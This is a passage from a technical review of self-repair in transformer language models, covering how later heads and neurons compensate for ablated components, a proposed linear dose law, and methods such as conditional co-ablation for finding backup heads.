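Rushing and Nanda looked for the pattern that whole MLP layers had shown in Chinchilla 7B, this time in individual neurons. They ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which sits just before the final MLP layer, and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most. For each token, they identified the neuron that restored the most. On many of these tokens, the neuron lowered the correct logit in the clean run and lowered it less after the ablation.

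The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct logit on these tokens. Someone who measured only the layer's total effect would have seen that effect increase and missed the cancelling neuron in the layer.

#### How many neurons do the work

A few neurons can account for much of the response. Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B and examined the tokens where its direct effect was highest. On more than 40% of these tokens, a single neuron in the final MLP layer restored at least 10% of that direct effect. If all 11,008 neurons in the layer contributed equally, each would restore less than 0.01%. Rushing and Nanda often found that the top few neurons together restored about as much as the entire layer, but they call this observation anecdotal.

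Many other neurons also change. Rushing and Nanda estimate that roughly 60% of the neurons in the final layer hardly respond, while the other 40% change by small amounts that largely cancel. For example, if five neurons raise the logit by a total of 0.4, while some of the hundreds of others raise it by a total of 0.5 and the rest lower it by 0.5, the layer's net response is 0.4. The five neurons then seem to account for the whole response, although most of the change happened in the others. In Pythia-410M, it took about 1,000 of the 4,096 neurons to account for half of the total absolute change.

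Some neurons that restore output are not erasing neurons. In GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models that Rushing and Nanda examined, most of the strongest repairing neurons typically had a negative direct effect in the clean run. In Llama-7B, only the top one did. Its other strong repairing neurons must have increased a contribution that was already positive or close to zero.

The neurons involved also vary from text to text. After ablating head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that restored the most on each selected token. No neuron made the list for more than 16% of these tokens, though the same neurons often seemed to respond repeatedly within a single prompt. The neurons probably vary because each erasing neuron lowers the scores of only a certain group of related words, so different predictions involve different neurons. Removing the top neurons found on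 one set of prompts may therefore do little to prevent compensation on another.

### Heads that suppress an existing prediction

Attention heads can also cancel earlier output. The clearest case is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. *Copy Suppression* illustrates how it works on ordinary text with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict that "love" will come again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" a more likely prediction.

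A head sets its attention by comparing a query vector, made from the stream at the current position, with a key vector for each position in the text so far. In head 10.7, the query depends mostly on what the network is about to predict, and each key depends on the token at that position. The query and key match when a predicted token has already occurred. The stronger the prediction, the more the head attends to the earlier occurrence and the more it lowers that token's logit.

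The head's weights support this account. The researchers built a query from the output direction of each token in the vocabulary and compared it with the keys of all the tokens. The best match was the same token in 95.72% of cases. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does. They kept only its attention to the 5% of tokens in the text that the network was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowers those tokens' logits. This reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original head's effect on the network's predictions. The account does not predict exactly when or how strongly the head will suppress a token.

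Self-repair follows from this mechanism. Without the name movers, the prediction of the right name is weaker, so the query matches that name less well and the negative heads subtract less. Head 10.7 can respond only to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9, because the third name mover, 10.0, is in the same layer and runs at the same time.

*Copy Suppression* measures each later head's share of the repair as the change in its contribution to the margin, divided by the total change across all later heads. A head that goes from −1.0 to −0.4 counts for 0.6, as does one that goes from 0.1 to 0.7. By this measure, the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed. Nearly all of that is copy suppression, because in this task the name movers almost entirely control how strongly these two heads act. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that suppressing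 heads supplied about a third of the compensation in GPT-2 XL.

Reduced suppression does not fully explain the compensation. It can raise a head's contribution to zero but not above it, yet Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 began to add to the right name's logit after the ablation, so the rise above zero must have another cause. *Copy Suppression* also found that the part of the residual stream pointing in the name's output direction had no large effect on self-repair. Later heads probably also respond to other information from the name movers, so it is a simplification to say that they respond to a match between a prediction and an earlier token.

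### Later heads that take over the work

The remaining repair by heads in the IOI task comes mostly from backups. To test whether their larger contribution supports the output or merely accompanies the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight documented backups at their outputs from the intact network. The backups still contributed their usual amount but could not increase it. The margin fell by a further 0.57 ± 0.09, so the increase does support the answer.

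This is only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' direct contribution grew. One reason may be that heads in later layers, including the suppressing head 11.10, make up for part of the new loss when the backups are frozen. Another is that the measured growth includes some rescaling.

They also removed the name movers in steps. As they removed more, the backups contributed more, while randomly chosen heads hardly changed. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight heads that co-ablation ranked highest, instead of the documented eight, the margin fell by 0.90. Freezing random groups of eight heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, though the falls varied widely. The documented backups are therefore only part of the group that takes over.

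#### What the later heads respond to

Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain this with what they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the stream holds a provisional answer, and many layers make updates that tend to reduce its remaining error. An early component writes a signal to the stream that a task, such as moving a name, is needed. The first head able to do the task does it and adds a signal that the task is complete, which keeps later heads with the same ability mostly inactive. If an experimenter removes the first head, the original signal stays in the stream and activates a later head.

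In an experiment on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream as it was when the name mover heads read it, and the backup heads began to move names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same cue, which something between them normally removes.

Rushing and Nanda also found heads that contribute less when they receive their own output. In GPT-2 medium, they added the output of head 21.1 to the stream it reads. The head's direct effect fell, and it fell further when they scaled the added output to three and five times its normal size. This would be expected if the output includes a signal that the head's task is already complete. Other heads became stronger when they received their own output, and some showed a mixture of both responses.

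The hypothesis does not cover every function. Previous-token and induction heads, for example, seem to have no later replacements. In the IOI task, the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name are part of a longer chain of steps that later layers could not easily repeat. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some functions are too basic, or require too many resources, for several layers to perform in turn.

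McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might produce backups for a different reason. If weight updates occasionally damage a component, the effect would resemble dropout, and a network that tolerates such damage would have an advantage during training, even if the backups were of no use afterwards. This explanation and iterative inference could both be true, because the first would explain why the ability to compensate exists and the second what triggers it.

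It is also unclear how completely one layer takes over for another. A removed attention layer may have supplied information to other components as well as raising the answer's logit. McGrath and colleagues point out that the layer that takes over might restore only the logit, or that other information too. They removed one layer at a time, and they say that telling these possibilities apart would require removing several together.

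### How the sources shift with depth

In Chinchilla 7B, the main source of compensation shifted from attention to MLP layers as McGrath and colleagues ablated later attention layers. Layer order partly explains such a shift, because only components after the ablation can respond. For a head in the last layer of a parallel model such as Pythia-160M, only the normalisation can respond. For a head one layer earlier, the final attention and MLP layers can too, and for a head in the middle of the network, many components can.

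But the order of the layers cannot fully explain the results in Chinchilla, because nearly all of the response to removing layer 23 came from MLP layers, even though at least eight attention layers follow it. The attention heads able to take over may be concentrated in a few layers. Layer 20, for instance, which took over from layer 18, is too early to respond to a loss at layer 23. The MLP layers that lower the leading token's logit are mostly late, so they can still respond.

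The pattern does not hold for every task, either. The name movers in GPT-2 small are in layers 9 and 10, and the last layer is 11, so they are about as far through the network as layer 23 is in Chinchilla. Yet in Gong and colleagues' measurements, almost all the compensation came from other heads. Attention heads copy names from the text, whereas the prompts for Chinchilla asked for facts that were not in the text. The depth of a removed part is therefore not enough to predict whether heads or MLP layers will compensate for it.

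## Whether compensation is a reaction or was there before

A later component may contribute more after an ablation for one of two reasons. The first is a switch, in which the network somehow detects the damage and activates a replacement that was idle until then. The second is standing opposition, in which the later component was already counteracting the ablated one in the intact network, and the ablation removes what it was counteracting. Words like "backup" and "self-repair" suggest a switch, while anti-erasure is a case of standing opposition. In a preprint from October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argue that standing opposition explains self-repair in general. If they are right, researchers could estimate how much a network will compensate without first removing anything from it, whereas a switch would only be visible after the ablation.

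### Why removal alone cannot settle it

An ablation compares only two states, one with the signal present and one with it gone. Suppose a later component lowers a logit by 1.0 in the intact network and has no effect on it after the ablation. Both explanations fit these two measurements, but they predict different values in between:

| Strength of the earlier signal | Standing opposition | Switch that acts below 20% |
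|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 75% | −0.75 | −1.0 |
| 50% | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 25% | −0.25 | −1.0 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

One of McGrath and colleagues' toy networks contains a pure switch, but their experiments on Chinchilla 7B replaced a layer's whole output, so they could not show whether real layers work the same way. Testing this requires weakening the signal gradually and checking whether the response changes linearly or jumps at a threshold.

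### A scale for the strength of a signal

Weakening a signal gradually requires defining its full strength and its zero. Ahmad and colleagues define both using pairs of statements. They took about 1,200 facts and made a false version of each by changing only the final detail, such as the city in a sentence about where a building stands. The model reads one statement and answers True or False. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, each averaged over several spellings.

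The experiments used four instruction-tuned models from 2024: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For each model, Ahmad and colleagues kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model.

In Llama, a single neuron accounted for much of the verdict, and in each of the other models two neurons did. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. When they replaced the core's activations with those from the partner statement, the margin fell by between 52.7% (Llama) and 56.6% (Mistral). In Llama, the margin summed over both statements of a pair dropped from 7.78 to 3.67 logits. Later parts of the network could respond during this test, so the percentages include any compensation.

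The strength of the signal, which they call the dose, depends on three numbers. Let v be the value to which the experimenter sets a core neuron, m the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and Δ its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement itself. Then

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Leaving the neuron at its normal value gives a dose of +1. Setting it to the midpoint gives 0, because the neuron then has the same value for the true statement and the false one. Setting it to the partner's value gives −1, a full inversion, so the neuron signals the opposite answer at its natural strength. Doses below −1 strengthen that signal further.

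### What zero ablation does on this scale

On this scale, zero ablation can invert a signal instead of removing it. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 on a statement and 0 on its partner. The midpoint is 2 and Δ is 0 − 4 = −4, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(−4) = −1. The dose is negative because zero is the activation that represents the opposite answer.

Now suppose the activations are 4 and 3. The midpoint is 3.5 and Δ is −1, so the dose is 2(3.5 − 0)/(−1) = −7. The neuron normally moves by only one unit between the two answers, but the ablation pushes it much further in that direction than either statement does. The table adds three cases, two of which are the same pairs from the partner's side.

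| Activation on the statement | Activation on the partner | Dose from zero ablation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −1 | Signal inverted |
| 4 | 3 | −7 | Opposite signal, seven times too strong |
| 0 | 4 | +1 | No change |
| 3 | 4 | +7 | Original signal, seven times too strong |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | Signal removed |

Mean ablation does better on average, with an average dose of about 0 if the reference texts contain equal numbers of true and false statements. The dose for a single pair can still be far from 0, and Ahmad and colleagues found values as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resample ablation with statements from the same task gives a dose near +1 when the replacement has the same answer and near −1 when it has the opposite answer, so the sign of the dose is close to random.

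This could account for some of the noise in earlier measurements. If the dose varies from prompt to prompt, a later component will seem erratic even if it responds to the dose in a regular way. It is less clear how far this applies to the ordinary text on which Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair, because a passage from a web page or a program has no obvious counterpart from which to calculate a dose.

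### A response close to a straight line

Ahmad and colleagues measure what a later unit contributes at a given dose by running the statement twice with the core held at that dose. In the second run, they also replace the unit's activation with its activation on the partner statement, where they hold the core at the opposite dose. The unit's contribution, E, is the drop in the margin from the first run to the second. E is positive when the unit supports the right answer and negative when it works against that answer.

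Their proposed law is

E = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the unit contributes at dose 0, from information that reaches it by routes other than the core. It can differ between true and false statements. The slope γ is how strongly the core's signal moves the unit, and it is the same for both. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes the core in proportion to the core's signal. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

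One counterweight is a neuron in layer 31 of Mistral that promotes words for "false". Its own term is about −0.39 and its slope about −0.40, so it lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact network, by 0.39 at dose 0, and hardly at all at full inversion. An experimenter who removed the core's signal would find that this neuron lowers the margin by 0.40 logits less than before, and might take it for a backup, even though it still favors the wrong answer at dose 0.

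Relays add to the damage instead of compensating for it. For example, the contribution of a Qwen neuron related to the word "actual" falls from 0.20 in the intact network to 0.15 at dose 0 and 0.10 at full inversion.

A linear response can also look exactly like a switch. Another neuron in Mistral, in layer 24, has an own term of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. These almost cancel in the intact network, leaving a contribution of about 0.002, so an ordinary search would miss the neuron. It supports the right answer by 0.095 at dose 0 and by nearly 0.19 at full inversion. The neuron matters little until the core fails, which is what researchers mean by a backup, but its response has no threshold. One could say that the neuron takes over or that the core stops holding it back, and the difference is largely one of wording, because both describe the same three numbers.

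#### How many units follow the law

Ahmad and colleagues chose candidate units from the weights alone, before applying any dose. A candidate had to raise or lower the logits of words for truth or falsity. Most candidates were single neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads or combinations of weights. The core could affect 81 of them, and 68 of those had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. All 18 in Llama were counterweights, while Mistral had 11 counterweights and 8 relays. The overall ratio is weak evidence about networks in general, because it depends on how the researchers picked the candidates.

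The 68 units are those that respond to the core, not those that passed a test of straightness. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

#### Testing for a threshold

Each line is fitted to only three doses, +1, 0 and −1, so a good fit is weak evidence against a switch. For example, suppose a unit outputs 1 when the core's activation is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and its output adds directly to the margin. The core's activation is 4 on a statement and 0 on its partner. At dose +1, the unit outputs 0 on the statement and 1 on the partner, a difference of −1. At dose 0, the core's activation is 2 on both, so the difference is 0. At dose −1, the two activations are swapped and the difference is +1. The three differences lie exactly on a straight line, even though the unit is a switch.

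At the half doses, the core is at 3 for one statement and 1 for the other. The unit outputs 0 for both, so the difference is 0, but the line predicts −0.5 at one half dose and +0.5 at the other. Most of the evidence against switches therefore comes from the half doses, which Ahmad and colleagues ran only after they had fixed the lines.

The predictions were off by a median of 9% of each unit's range, compared with 25% for the switch in this example. The lines explained 65% of the variation at the half doses in Mistral, 80% in Gemma and about 90% in Llama and Qwen. These results make sharp thresholds unlikely for most of the units, particularly those with large effects.

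The response is slightly curved, not exactly straight. If measurement error alone explained the gaps between the fits and the data, the squared gaps, scaled by that error, would add up to a few hundred over the 324 measurements. The total was 7,501 for straight lines and 1,188 for curves with one bend. Ahmad and colleagues claim only that the response is smooth and that a line is a good first approximation.

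#### Reading the slope from the weights

If the opposition is built into the network, it should be visible in the weights. For each unit, Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes to the residual stream with the vectors the unit uses to read from it. They scored the match against 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Units with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations ranging from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma.

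The score ranks units but does not give the size of the slope. It also does not distinguish a counterweight from a relay, so an experimenter still has to intervene to learn the direction of a unit's effect. The score tracks the unit's contribution in the intact network about as well as it tracks the slope, and because that contribution already includes the slope, the experiment cannot separate the two.

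### The same test on the name movers

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small with the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Other researchers had already chosen the model, the task and the heads. The core was two of the three name mover heads, 9.6 and 9.9. The test used 300 pairs of sentences, and the sentences in each pair were identical except that the two names were swapped.

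Ten heads of the known circuit come after the core. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights:

| Head | Role in the circuit | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |

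In this experiment the later head's replacement value came from the intact network, so the three fitted doses do not automatically fall on a straight line, unlike those for the switch described above. The lines still fitted closely and predicted the half doses mostly to within measurement error. This makes the GPT-2 result better evidence for a straight line than you would expect from its small size. But the count of seven depends on the method. When Ahmad and colleagues took the replacement value from the altered network, as they had in the larger models, all ten heads had reliable slopes.

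Of the three exceptions, heads 10.1 and 10.6 hardly responded. The response of head 11.10, the other negative name mover, was curved, falling and then rising as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that 11.10 reads the core largely through head 10.7. When they controlled 10.7 together with the core, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. A curved response can therefore come from an intermediate component rather than from a switch inside the component being measured.

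Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, dominates the response, with a slope seven times the next largest. The slopes of all the backup heads tested add up to only 0.32. This is hard to reconcile with the measurements by Gong and colleagues, in which the documented backups supplied about half of the recovery. They found that head 10.6 tripled its contribution, whereas here its slope is indistinguishable from zero. But Gong and colleagues set all three name movers to zero and measured direct effects, while Ahmad and colleagues shifted two of them along the dose scale and measured how much the margin changed when they overwrote each later head. Which heads seem to compensate evidently depends a good deal on how the experimenter disturbs the network and what they measure.

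### How far the law reaches

The law holds only for doses between +1 and −1. Past full inversion the response levels off and 58 of the 68 units no longer follow their lines, so the law does not reliably predict the effect of zero ablation, which is at dose −7. The limit also matters for units whose contribution changes sign, such as a counterweight that turns from opposing the right answer to supporting it. Ahmad and colleagues found where the sign changed for 53 units, including both counterweights and relays. In 32 of them it changed only past full inversion, when the core was signalling the wrong answer more strongly than it would on any real statement. A counterweight that supports the right answer at such a dose is still opposing the core, as it did in the intact network.

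Zero and mean ablation set the core to the same value whether the statement is true or false. Within the law's range, no later unit can then get this distinction from the core, however much that unit's contribution rises. If the model still distinguishes true from false, the information must reach the output by another route. A relaxed counterweight only increases that information's effect on the output.

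The evidence comes from one kind of question in the four larger models and one kind of sentence in GPT-2 small, always measured at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the law applies when a model writes a longer answer. They also say their results do not rule out a true switch, a unit that has almost no connection to the core in the intact network and becomes active only under ablation. A search that starts from words for truth and falsity could easily miss such a unit.

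Rushing and Nanda concluded in 2024 that self-repair was too irregular to have a single mechanism, but Ahmad and colleagues propose their law as that mechanism. They make a good case that many compensating units were already active before the intervention, and that some of the apparent irregularity comes from uncontrolled doses. But the law does not cover the final normalisation, which also restores output when an experimenter deletes a component, and no one has yet shown that the law accounts for the scatter on ordinary text. For now, it is better to treat standing opposition as one common mechanism among others.

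### Why networks compensate at all

A straight-line response describes how compensating units behave but doesn't explain why training produces them. Ahmad and colleagues found the same response in their four models before instruction tuning. In Mistral, the compensating units restored about a quarter of the lost margin before instruction tuning and 8 to 11% afterwards. The cause must therefore lie in the architecture or the original training on text.

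Compensation can occur without dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected as its cause in 2022. McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout or stochastic depth, a related technique that skips whole layers at random. Dropout may still strengthen compensation in models that use it. Comparing models that differ only in their use of dropout would show whether it does.

McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that a network would devote parameters to protecting against damage that never occurs in use, so they conjectured that weight updates sometimes cause such damage during training. They also mention a suggested alternative, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and the features overlap. They did not test either idea.

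Compensation is easier to explain if some units already oppose earlier ones before anything is ablated. A unit that partly cancels an earlier one can be useful in the intact network, as copy suppression is when it makes a model less overconfident. Training could then favour the unit even if no component ever broke, and the compensation after an ablation would be a by-product.

#### Iterative inference

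Rushing and Nanda also explain compensation by what layers do in the intact network. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, each layer corrects the remaining error in a draft answer. Their evidence includes the heads that contribute less when they receive their own output, as well as earlier findings that predictions build up gradually over many layers and that models stay fairly accurate without their last layer.

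In their experiment, the backup heads receive the residual stream that the name movers read. This is equivalent to setting every attention head and MLP layer in between to zero, which is itself a drastic ablation, so the experiment supports the hypothesis less than it first seems to. Functions that seem to have no later replacement, such as induction, also count against the hypothesis as a general account.

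Where the hypothesis applies, it is compatible with the dose law. The later head does less the more strongly an earlier head has marked a task as complete, which makes it a counterweight to the earlier head. The task, still unfinished after an ablation, would be part of the later head's own term. On this view, the rule connecting the two heads existed before the ablation, and only the later head's activity is new.

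#### Residual networks as ensembles

In networks with a residual stream, information can skip any layer, so it can take many paths of different lengths from input to output. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2016 study of image classifiers by Veit and colleagues, which found that such networks behave like a collection of shallower networks, with layers that often do not depend on one another. Language models can also tolerate changes to their layers. Lad and colleagues reported in 2024 that models kept 72 to 95% of their predictions when middle layers were deleted or swapped.

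This explains why losing a layer often does little harm, but not why another layer contributes more afterwards, as attention layer 20 did in Chinchilla after layer 18 was ablated. If the paths were fully independent, the surviving ones would behave as before, which is redundancy rather than self-repair.

#### Training on noisy text

Ordinary text contains misspellings, missing words and other errors, so a model trained on it might learn to recover from damage in general, including damage inside the network. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested whether a model needs such training to recover from damaged input. They trained two small transformers, with 4 and 10 layers, to continue error-free number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The models could still often give the right next number after the researchers corrupted part of the sequence, and accuracy fell to 50%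 only when about 40% of the numbers were wrong.

Further training on moderately corrupted sequences raised that level to 90%. Noise in training therefore greatly strengthens recovery, but recovery can arise without it. Removing all eight attention heads from one layer at a time left accuracy close to normal on average, so recovery did not depend on one specialised layer of heads. Garg and Beck describe recovery from bad input as related to, but distinct from, self-repair, and their result can't show whether training on noisy text makes language models better at compensating for ablated parts.

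#### Side effects of unnatural activations

Some compensation may have no function. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models self-repair on purpose. They changed their minds about part of it because of the role of the final normalisation, and they think many other cases may prove equally uninteresting once understood. But they also estimate that rescaling by the normalisation leaves much of self-repair unexplained.

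The smaller doses in the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues avoid one source of such side effects, extreme activations. Between +1 and −1, each core neuron stays between two values it takes on real statements. The later units still respond, so extreme activations cannot be the whole explanation. The combination of activations is still artificial, because at full inversion the core signals "false" while most of the residual stream comes from a true statement, and perhaps no text would ever put the network in that state.

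## Finding the components that take over

Removing a behaviour requires finding the backup components as well as those that produce it in the intact network. The usual method is to ablate one component at a time and select those whose removal changes the output. This fails when either of two components can produce the output alone, because removing one changes little while the other still works.

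Ablating the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small together does far more damage than their separate ablations suggest. Testing every combination of heads would reveal such groups, but the number of combinations grows too fast with group size for this to be practical. The model's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and a search of all of these could still miss a group of eleven.

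### Why an idle backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components one by one in the intact network can miss a backup completely. Their proof uses a small network with a primary component, a backup and an irrelevant component. Let q be 1 while the primary component is present and 0 once it is removed. Let b be the backup's activation, which is 1 normally and 0 under ablation. The output is

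output = q + (1 − q) × b

The irrelevant component also has an activation of 1, but it does not appear in the equation.

| Components ablated | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Backup | 1 |
| Irrelevant component | 1 |
| Primary | 1 |
| Primary and irrelevant component | 1 |
| Primary and backup | 0 |

In the intact network, the backup and the irrelevant component have the same activation, and ablating either one does not change the output. Their gradients, the rates at which the output changes as their activations change, are also equal. The backup's gradient is 1 − q, which is zero while the primary component is present. Any score calculated from these three measurements is therefore the same for both components. They differ only after the primary component is removed, when the output depends entirely on the backup.

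The proof covers the extreme case of a backup that contributes nothing in the intact network. The real backups in GPT-2 small already contribute a little there, so they leave some trace.

### Conditional co-ablation

The example suggests measuring each component twice, with the primary component present and with it removed. Gong and colleagues turn this into a procedure called conditional co-ablation:

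1. Choose the primary set and run the intact network on some prompts, recording the logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and record how far the logits move.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the logits again, as a new reference.
4. Keep the primary set ablated, ablate each candidate as well, and record how far the logits move from the new reference.
5. Subtract the size of the effect in step 2 from the size in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

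The score is therefore

growth = effect with the primary set removed − effect with the primary set present

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact network. An effect that raises every logit equally has size zero, and changes to the logits of very unlikely tokens count for little. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the prompts don't need labels.

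The subtraction separates backups from heads that matter all the time. Suppose one head has an effect of 0.10 with the primary set present and 0.12 with it removed, while another goes from 0.001 to 0.08. The first head has the larger effect after the removal, but its effect grew by only 0.02, while the second head's grew by 0.079, so the second is the better candidate for a backup.

Computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Scoring the 141 other heads in GPT-2 small takes about six seconds on one GPU, and scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B takes about six minutes.

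### Results on the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking by giving the procedure the three name movers and checking where it ranked the eight documented backups. They report the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Score used to rank the heads | Network state measured | ROC-AUC |
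|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score (AtP*) | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Change in the AtP* score | Both | 0.938 |
| Growth in the ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 |
| Ratio of the two ablation effects | Both | 0.984 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. The choice of score matters much less, since a gradient method did almost as well as ablation once it used both states. The ratio scored higher than the difference, but the gap was not statistically clear. Gong and colleagues prefer the difference partly because the ratio becomes unstable when a head's effect in the intact network is close to zero.

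Only eight of the 141 candidates are documented backups, so the ranking can reach an ROC-AUC of 0.941 and still place many other heads near the top. Its top eight include four documented backups, and its top 20 include six. Some of the apparent mistakes may be real backups, since Wang and colleagues called their cut-off arbitrary. The best score computed from the intact network put none of the documented backups in its top eight.

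#### Does the choice of primary set matter?

To rule out the possibility that the method finds heads that become more important after any damage of this size, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 closest to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Using these sets in place of the name movers gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40, below chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, as expected if the backups compensate specifically for the name movers.

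The primary set doesn't have to be complete. Supplying just one of the three name movers still gave a score of 0.94. Including unrelated heads did more harm, and adding four of them to the correct three lowered the score to 0.74.

#### Do the heads it finds carry the repair?

The freezing tests by Gong and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that they do. Freezing the documented backups so they could not rise from 0.57 to 1.68 reduced the margin by 0.57, and freezing the top eight in the ranking reduced it by 0.90.

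However, a large loss from freezing does not show that the frozen heads took over the task. Freezing the top eight heads from the intact AtP* ranking caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. Another ranking, with a loss of 1.62, repeatedly included head 10.7, which compensates partly by suppressing the right name less, and freezing also prevents that.

Another test is whether a proposed circuit, the set of heads thought to carry out the task, responds to damage as the whole network does. Gong and colleagues kept only the circuit's heads active and measured how much the margin changed when they removed the name movers. They define the circuit's incompleteness as the difference between this change and the change when the same heads are removed from the whole network.

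| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
| With the top eight from conditional co-ablation | 0.24 |
| With the eight heads that have the largest effect after the removal | 0.18 |
| Documented circuit | 0.30 |

The heads found by conditional co-ablation closed about half of the gap. The heads with the largest effect after the removal closed more of it, even though only one of them was a documented backup. A circuit can therefore reproduce the network's response to damage without containing the same backups.

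Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers together with the eight heads they had found, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The margins differed by 0.99 logits on average. Removing eight random heads instead of the ones they had found gave a difference of 1.24, so the method was only modestly better than chance on this measure. It matched the documented backups more closely on the full set of output probabilities.

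Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps until their output was zero. At each step, the size of the backups' output grew by 3.6% to 3.9% of its normal value. This steady growth fits the linear response that Ahmad and colleagues describe better than it fits backups switching on at a threshold, although an average over eight heads could hide individual heads that switch on at different points.

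#### Other traces in the intact network

Some signs of a backup head are visible without ablation. The documented backups attend to the right name about six times as strongly as other heads do, and ranking heads by this attention alone identifies the backups with an ROC-AUC of 0.96. Ranking heads by how closely their activity correlates with that of the name movers gives 0.93.

The proof covers only a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone, so these results do not contradict it. They do show that conditional co-ablation was not the only way to find these particular backups. The attention test, however, depends on knowing in advance that the task consists of copying a name from one place to another, and few behaviours have such a clear signature.

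### How well the method generalises

Only GPT-2 small's name movers have a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues had to measure repair directly in other cases. They removed a primary set of heads, fixed one other head's output to its value in the intact network, and recorded how much more performance fell. They then checked whether the heads with high growth scores also caused the largest falls when fixed this way.

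They did this for four primary sets in GPT-2 small, each with three kinds of prompt. The agreement was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but weak. The mean rank correlation was 0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Primary set | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.204 |
| Induction heads | 0.193 |
| Heads that steer attention away from the repeated name | 0.066 |
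| Heads that detect a repeated token | 0.030 |

The growth score helps somewhat in identifying which heads repair other functions, but a ranking based on it would often be wrong. The correlation is low even for the name movers, where the documented backups stood out. Ranking every head by its exact share of the repair is harder than picking out a few strong backups, and the many heads with almost no role add noise.

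The evidence from other models concerns groups of heads. In each of eight models, with up to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by growth score. In all eight, removing these ten heads did more damage than removing ten random ones. In three, however, removing the ten next-strongest induction heads instead did even more damage. AtP*, which does not measure the damaged network, did slightly better on average than conditional co-ablation.

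Conditional co-ablation also needs a primary set of components to start from, and Gong and colleagues treat finding that set as a separate problem. Earlier researchers had already found the name movers, but an engineer who wants to change a model's goal would first have to find the components that carry it, and self-repair can interfere with that search too.

### Gradients corrected for cancellation

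Ablating every component separately is slow in a large model, so many searches estimate the effects from gradients. They multiply each component's gradient by the planned change in its activation. One backward pass computes the gradients for all components.

Self-repair distorts gradient-based estimates of a component's importance. Suppose that a one-unit increase in a component's output directly adds 1.0 to a logit, and that a later layer responds by subtracting 0.95. The gradient is then only 0.05, so the component looks unimportant. AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) includes a correction called GradDrop, which recalculates the gradient once for each layer, leaving out that layer's contribution, and averages the absolute values of the results. Leaving out the layer that cancels the signal returns the gradient to 1.0, which raises the average.

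*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem inside a single attention head. The head scores each position in the text, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If a researcher suppresses one position's score, the other positions receive more weight. When one of those positions holds the same information, the head's output stays the same.

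In their example, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and hold the values 1, 1 and 0. The output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. Suppressing the first position moves all the weight to the second, and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only when both positions are suppressed.

The gradient for a position's score shows the same effect:

gradient for position j = sⱼ × Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

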